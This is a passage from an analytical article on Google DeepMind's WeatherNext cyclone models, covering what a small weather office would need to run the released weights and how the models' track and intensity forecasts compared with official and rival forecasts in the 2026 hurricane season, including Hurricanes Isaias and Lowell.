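The clearest documented use outside Google is by kashif, who converted the networks for Transformers, a widely used software library, and ran WeatherNext Cyclones for one six-hour step. The model's error in sea-level pressure was less than a fifth of the error from assuming the pressure would not change. The conversion leaves out the tracker, so users who want storm tracks still need Google's original code.

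kashif could not test WeatherNext 2 in the same way. That model needs the 100-metre wind as an input, and the public sample data don't contain it. kashif could only confirm that all the weights had ended up in the right places.

No weather agency appears to have announced that it runs the released weights. The experience of the NHC and the Met Office shows that the forecasts are useful, but Google produced those forecasts on its own chips, so it doesn't show that an agency can easily make them itself. Four months is a short time for a public agency to adopt new software, and some agencies may be testing it without having said so.

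### What a weather office would still need

If the weather office on the island in Marlow's path wanted to run the full model itself, it would first need ECMWF's latest analysis every six hours. Each analysis contains 86 million values, which take up about 345 megabytes at four bytes per value. A decent internet connection can handle that. According to kashif's documentation, ECMWF publishes open data under a licence that permits reuse. The office would have to check that the free data include every variable the model needs and arrive soon enough.

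Most of the computing that users of the model don't see goes into the analysis. Google DeepMind's slides refer to 800 million observations a day and about 20 satellites from five agencies. Combining such observations into one picture of the atmosphere takes a physics-based model and a supercomputer, so the island still relies on ECMWF's. One of the study's referees objected that WeatherNext Cyclones does none of this work, called data assimilation, and so falls short of an end-to-end forecasting system. The developers agreed and made the model's dependence on the analysis explicit in the paper.

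The office also needs Marlow's current position and wind to start the tracker and to correct a forecast that is already six hours old. For a storm far from land, a small country usually depends on satellites and a larger centre's judgement.

Staff then have to run the system four times a day through the cyclone season, even when a storm cuts the power. Saving every weather map from a 50-member ensemble would take about a terabyte per run, so they would probably keep only the storm tables and the maps for their own region. They might also have to convert the wind speeds, because the model predicts one-minute averages and a country that bases its warnings on ten-minute averages would otherwise overstate the storm's strength.

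Before relying on the model, the office should test it on familiar storms, using the versions with earlier training cut-offs. Testing it on one eight-day cyclone, with a 50-member forecast every six hours, would take about 27 hours on one chip. But a few local storms can reveal only large errors, and wind records are often less certain where no aircraft fly into storms. The model's weather maps include six-hour rainfall, but the study's cyclone tests don't score it. The office should check the rainfall forecasts separately, because floods are a greater danger than wind for many islands.

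An office that can't run the model can download Google's own cyclone forecasts from Weather Lab for free, without any special hardware. But Google can change or close the website at any time, whereas it can't revoke the licence on weights that people have already downloaded.

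## The 2026 hurricane season

In the first months of its second live season, Google's model again forecast storm tracks better than the official forecasters. Lowry (2026) wrote in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, by 6 September 2026, the model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. They did well against those of HAFS and similar regional models, but the NHC's weighted consensus, HCCA, forecast intensity better.

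Lowry calls the model "Google DeepMind", as most forecasters do, and doesn't specify a version. The WeatherNext 2 update entered service in October 2025, so some or all of these forecasts may have come from it rather than from the network that ran in 2025.

### Where the 30% comes from

James Franklin, the retired NHC forecaster who co-wrote the *Nature* study, compiled the figures, which pool storms from the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Lowry doesn't say how many storms or forecasts they include. The Atlantic had reached its fifth name, Edouard, and the eastern Pacific its twelfth, Lowell, so the sample probably included about 17 named storms.

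Four of the five Atlantic storms lasted less than five days, so hardly any of the five-day forecast cases can have come from the Atlantic. Bertha, the longest-lived, lasted about five days and could have supplied one or two cases at most. The 30% figure therefore comes almost entirely from Pacific storms.

This makes the improvement on 2025 look smaller. The model's five-day forecasts that year beat the NHC's by only about 6% across the Atlantic and eastern Pacific combined, but by 22% in the eastern Pacific alone. The fairer comparison is between 22% in 2025 and 30% in early 2026, and that difference could easily come from a different set of storms. The early 2026 figures also provide almost no evidence on whether the model had improved at five days in the Atlantic, where it was slightly worse than the official forecast in 2025.

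The imbalance lasted all season because one of the strongest El Niño events on record suppressed Atlantic storms and favored Pacific ones. The table combines totals from NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026), and WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Accumulated cyclone energy measures how strong a season's storms were and how long they lasted.

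| | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Named storms | 10 | 20 |
| Hurricanes | 1 | 10 |
| Major hurricanes (Category 3 or higher) | 1 | 8 |
| Category 5 hurricanes | 0 | 3 |
| Accumulated cyclone energy | 20.4 | 359.5, including the central Pacific |

The Pacific storms would have been a good test of intensity forecasts. Hurricane Polo's central pressure fell to 892 hectopascals, the second lowest on record for an eastern Pacific hurricane, after Patricia's. But Polo formed after Franklin's September cut-off, and nobody appears to have published scores for the model's forecasts of it.

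In 2025, HAFS had much lower intensity errors than Google's model at four and five days in the eastern Pacific. The 2026 sample came mostly from the Pacific, so if Google's model did well against HAFS, that would suggest that it had become better at forecasting intensity there or that HAFS had become worse. It is hard to tell without the errors at each lead time.

HCCA's lead on intensity is also harder to interpret than it was in 2025. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told the news agency AFP that the center had added Google's model to some of its track and intensity consensus aids in 2026 (eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026)). Brown didn't name those aids, but if HCCA is one of them, its lead over Google's model may come partly from using that model's forecasts.

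Final figures for the season don't seem to be out yet. The latest summary is from mid-October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, in Franklin's preliminary data at that point, the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The preliminary figures for 2025 made the model's intensity forecasts in the eastern Pacific look better than they were, so the preliminary 2026 figures warrant some caution too.

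### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026 and the first to make landfall in the United States since Milton in 2024. It gave the model its first test against a hurricane heading for the US coast. (Times are Universal Time.)

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 29 September | Google's model shows that a cyclone could form |
| 3 October | The NHC first identifies a possible area for formation |
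| 6 October, 21:00 | A tropical depression forms in the Bay of Campeche, off Mexico |
| 7 October, 09:00 | The depression becomes Tropical Storm Isaias |
| 8 October, 03:30 | Isaias becomes a hurricane |
| 9 October, 12:20 | Isaias reaches Category 3; its winds peak at about 105 knots |
| 10 October, 01:30 | Landfall near Destin, Florida, with winds of about 90 knots (Category 2) |

The first row is based on AFP's report that the model showed the storm as a possibility a full week before it formed, which would be four days before the NHC first mentioned the area. But AFP doesn't give a probability, and a single member out of 50 would be enough to show that a cyclone "could" form. Judging the signal would require knowing how many of the model's other possible storms that autumn never developed.

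After Isaias formed, the physics-based models predicted a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore in Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster one that would hit Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Google's model forecast a landfall in the western Panhandle "right out of the gate", according to Meszaros, while conventional models at first predicted one in south-eastern Louisiana, roughly 150 nautical miles further west.

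The track and intensity forecasts may be connected, since a storm's strength affects which winds steer it, as it did with Melissa. Isaias went from a depression to a hurricane in about 30 hours, so a model that predicted slower strengthening may have based its track on the wrong winds. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina, compared the ensembles after the storm. Lowry reports that Google's were closest to the landfall point and, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

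The timing error could have been as dangerous as the error in location. If a county in the Panhandle needs 48 hours to evacuate and starts 48 hours before the predicted landfall, a hurricane that arrives a day early leaves it only half the time it needs.

HurriLab also scored each ensemble with the energy score, which the developers had used in their own tests, and corrected it so that larger ensembles had no advantage. The score is the members' average error minus half the average distance between them, and lower is better. If an ensemble's members miss the storm by 100 nautical miles on average and are 100 nautical miles apart on average, the score is 100 − 50 = 50. If they miss by the same distance but are only 20 nautical miles apart, the score is 100 − 10 = 90. The score therefore penalizes ensembles whose members cluster tightly in the wrong place. Google's ensembles had the lowest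 scores at every lead time.

This is strong evidence about Isaias, because the two groups of models gave clearly different forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. But Isaias is only one storm, and the physics-based ensembles did unusually badly on it. Their track errors were more than double their five-year average, and the gap between the two groups is usually smaller. Isaias was also a tropical cyclone for only about three and a half days, long enough for only about 15 overlapping official forecasts.

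HurriLab isn't fully independent either. Its founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the NHC's adoption of AI models and co-wrote the *Nature* study before starting the company in June. Both the season's running scores and the most detailed analysis of Isaias therefore come from people who co-wrote the study. The Isaias result has some outside support, since NHC director Michael Brennan also said that the model had the best track forecasts.

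The model did less well on the storm's strength. Brennan said the NHC's blend of models was better at this, but he gave no figures. At least nine people died in the United States, six of them in Florida, and the damage exceeded $2 billion.

### Rival AI models

Two public agencies now run AI ensembles that compete with Google's. ECMWF launched one in July 2025, and the US weather service followed in December, so 2026 was the American system's first hurricane season. NHC forecasters use AI models from both agencies.

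| Ensemble | Track forecasts for Isaias |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, all current versions | Best at every lead time |
| ECMWF's AI ensemble | Behind Google's, well ahead of the physics-based ensembles |
| US AI ensemble | Also in the middle group |
| ECMWF's and the US physics-based ensembles | A distant third |

All the AI ensembles beat all the physics-based ones on track in this storm, so other AI models shared much of Google's advantage over traditional models. Google's lead over the other AI ensembles was smaller than their lead over the physics-based ones.

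The size of that step over a whole season is unclear, because Franklin's September figures leave out both ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model. Lowry wrote that Google's model was beating all other publicly available track guidance, but the comparison didn't include ECMWF's AI model, which had been about as good on track in 2025. Google's model may well have beaten ECMWF's AI model over the 2026 season, as it did for Isaias, but the published season averages don't show this.

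The two models differ more clearly in their intensity forecasts. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted intensity less accurately than a simple statistical baseline. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction, applied after the model has run, that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. Lowry thought the correction could make the model a true competitor. So far it works only on the model's single forecast, and Lowry advised readers to keep distrusting the ensemble's forecasts of low intensity for the rest of the season.

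If the correction also works for the ensemble, a public agency would be giving forecasters a second AI system that can predict both track and intensity. Gizmodo gave Google's model the award partly because it predicts both at once, and a second such system would weaken that reason.

### Hurricane Lowell and other weak spots

The best-documented problem of the season occurred with Hurricane Lowell, a storm for which the model had the lowest average track error. Lowell, one of the three Category 5 hurricanes in the Pacific, passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in early September. In the 72 hours before its closest approach, the forecasts shifted far to the east, and the two islands suddenly faced a possible direct hit.

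Google's forecasts jumped back and forth before settling on the eastward shift, while the official forecasts moved east gradually. According to Local 10, Franklin wrote on Bluesky that the official forecast seemed to have "homed in" on Lowell's track faster and with more consistent timing.

It may seem odd that a forecast can have the lowest errors and still be slower to settle on the right answer. Suppose Marlow, the invented storm, will pass directly over the island's port. Here is where five successive forecasts put its centre, in nautical miles from the port:

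| Forecast | Model | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 east | 50 west |
| Second | 40 west | 40 west |
| Third | 10 east | 30 west |
| Fourth | 30 west | 20 west |
| Fifth | 0 | 10 west |
| Average error | 20 | 30 |
| Average change between forecasts | 45 | 10 |

The model's average error is a third smaller, but its forecasts keep switching the port between the storm's stronger right-hand side and its weaker left. The official forecast is further off on average, but each update puts the storm closer to the port, which gives officials a clear direction to plan for. The verification figures for track measure only accuracy, not this consistency. Lowry notes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, which helps explain why forecasters who can see the model's output still have larger errors than the model.

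Franklin deserves some credit for publishing this analysis, since it is unflattering to a model he helped evaluate. The model's other documented weaknesses are that it forecast Isaias's intensity poorly and that HCCA's intensity forecasts were more accurate. Nobody appears to have reported a 2026 storm for which the model's track forecast failed badly.

The model could still have made several poor forecasts despite an average lead of 30%, and neither Franklin nor the NHC seems to have published scores for individual storms. Journalists wrote mostly about Isaias, which hit the United States and which the model forecast well.

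There seem to be no published scores of the model's live forecasts for the western Pacific, the Indian Ocean or the South Pacific. Those regions had more than half of the roughly 90 named storms that had formed worldwide by early December, while only about 35 formed in the Atlantic or the eastern and central Pacific.

### What forecasters made of it

After Isaias, Lowry told Meszaros that Google's was "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen". Results from two live seasons support this for track forecasts in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Lowry also said that AI developers were making a decade's worth of progress in a year. The improvement from earlier models to this one fits that description, but the 2026 results don't show another improvement as large.

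Hogsett was more measured, describing a big increase in skill compared with recent decades while expecting no model to be perfect in his lifetime.

Brown, at the NHC, also praised the AI models, saying they performed quite well on Isaias's track and seemed good at quickly predicting shifts in complicated steering winds. He named Google's model and HCCA as two of the center's best aids for track and intensity. But he warned that individual models can "wildly flip" their forecasts from one cycle to the next, as Google's did for Lowell, and concluded that human specialists matter more than ever.

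One of his reasons is that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. This is right in practice, although the model receives such data indirectly through ECMWF's analysis. If an aircraft finds at noon that Marlow's centre has re-formed 30 nautical miles to the north, the forecaster can use that immediately. Shifting the model's older run north would correct the storm's position but not how the model represents its structure.

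### WeatherNext 3

By 10 September, Weather Lab was showing cyclone forecasts from WeatherNext 3, which it labelled experimental, with 64 ensemble members per storm. The NHC has an agreement to work with Google on model development and is helping with the successor to the model it uses now. Ferran Alet, who leads Google DeepMind's cyclone work, told AFP that the company uses the same model for hurricanes and everyday weather, so upgrading the general model also upgrades the cyclone forecasts.

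Forecasters may not have gained anything from the change yet. With 64 members, probabilities come in steps of about 1.6 percentage points, slightly finer than with 50 and much coarser than with the 1,000-member ensemble. In HurriLab's comparison for Isaias, all the current versions of Google's model were practically tied. Lowry doesn't list the versions, but they probably included WeatherNext 3, which had been on Weather Lab for at least a month.

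The tie in one storm, Isaias, doesn't rule out a useful improvement. The model's three-day track error in the Atlantic averaged 67 nautical miles in 2025, so a 5% improvement would reduce it by about 3 nautical miles. Isaias was so short-lived that only about three forecasts could be scored at that range.
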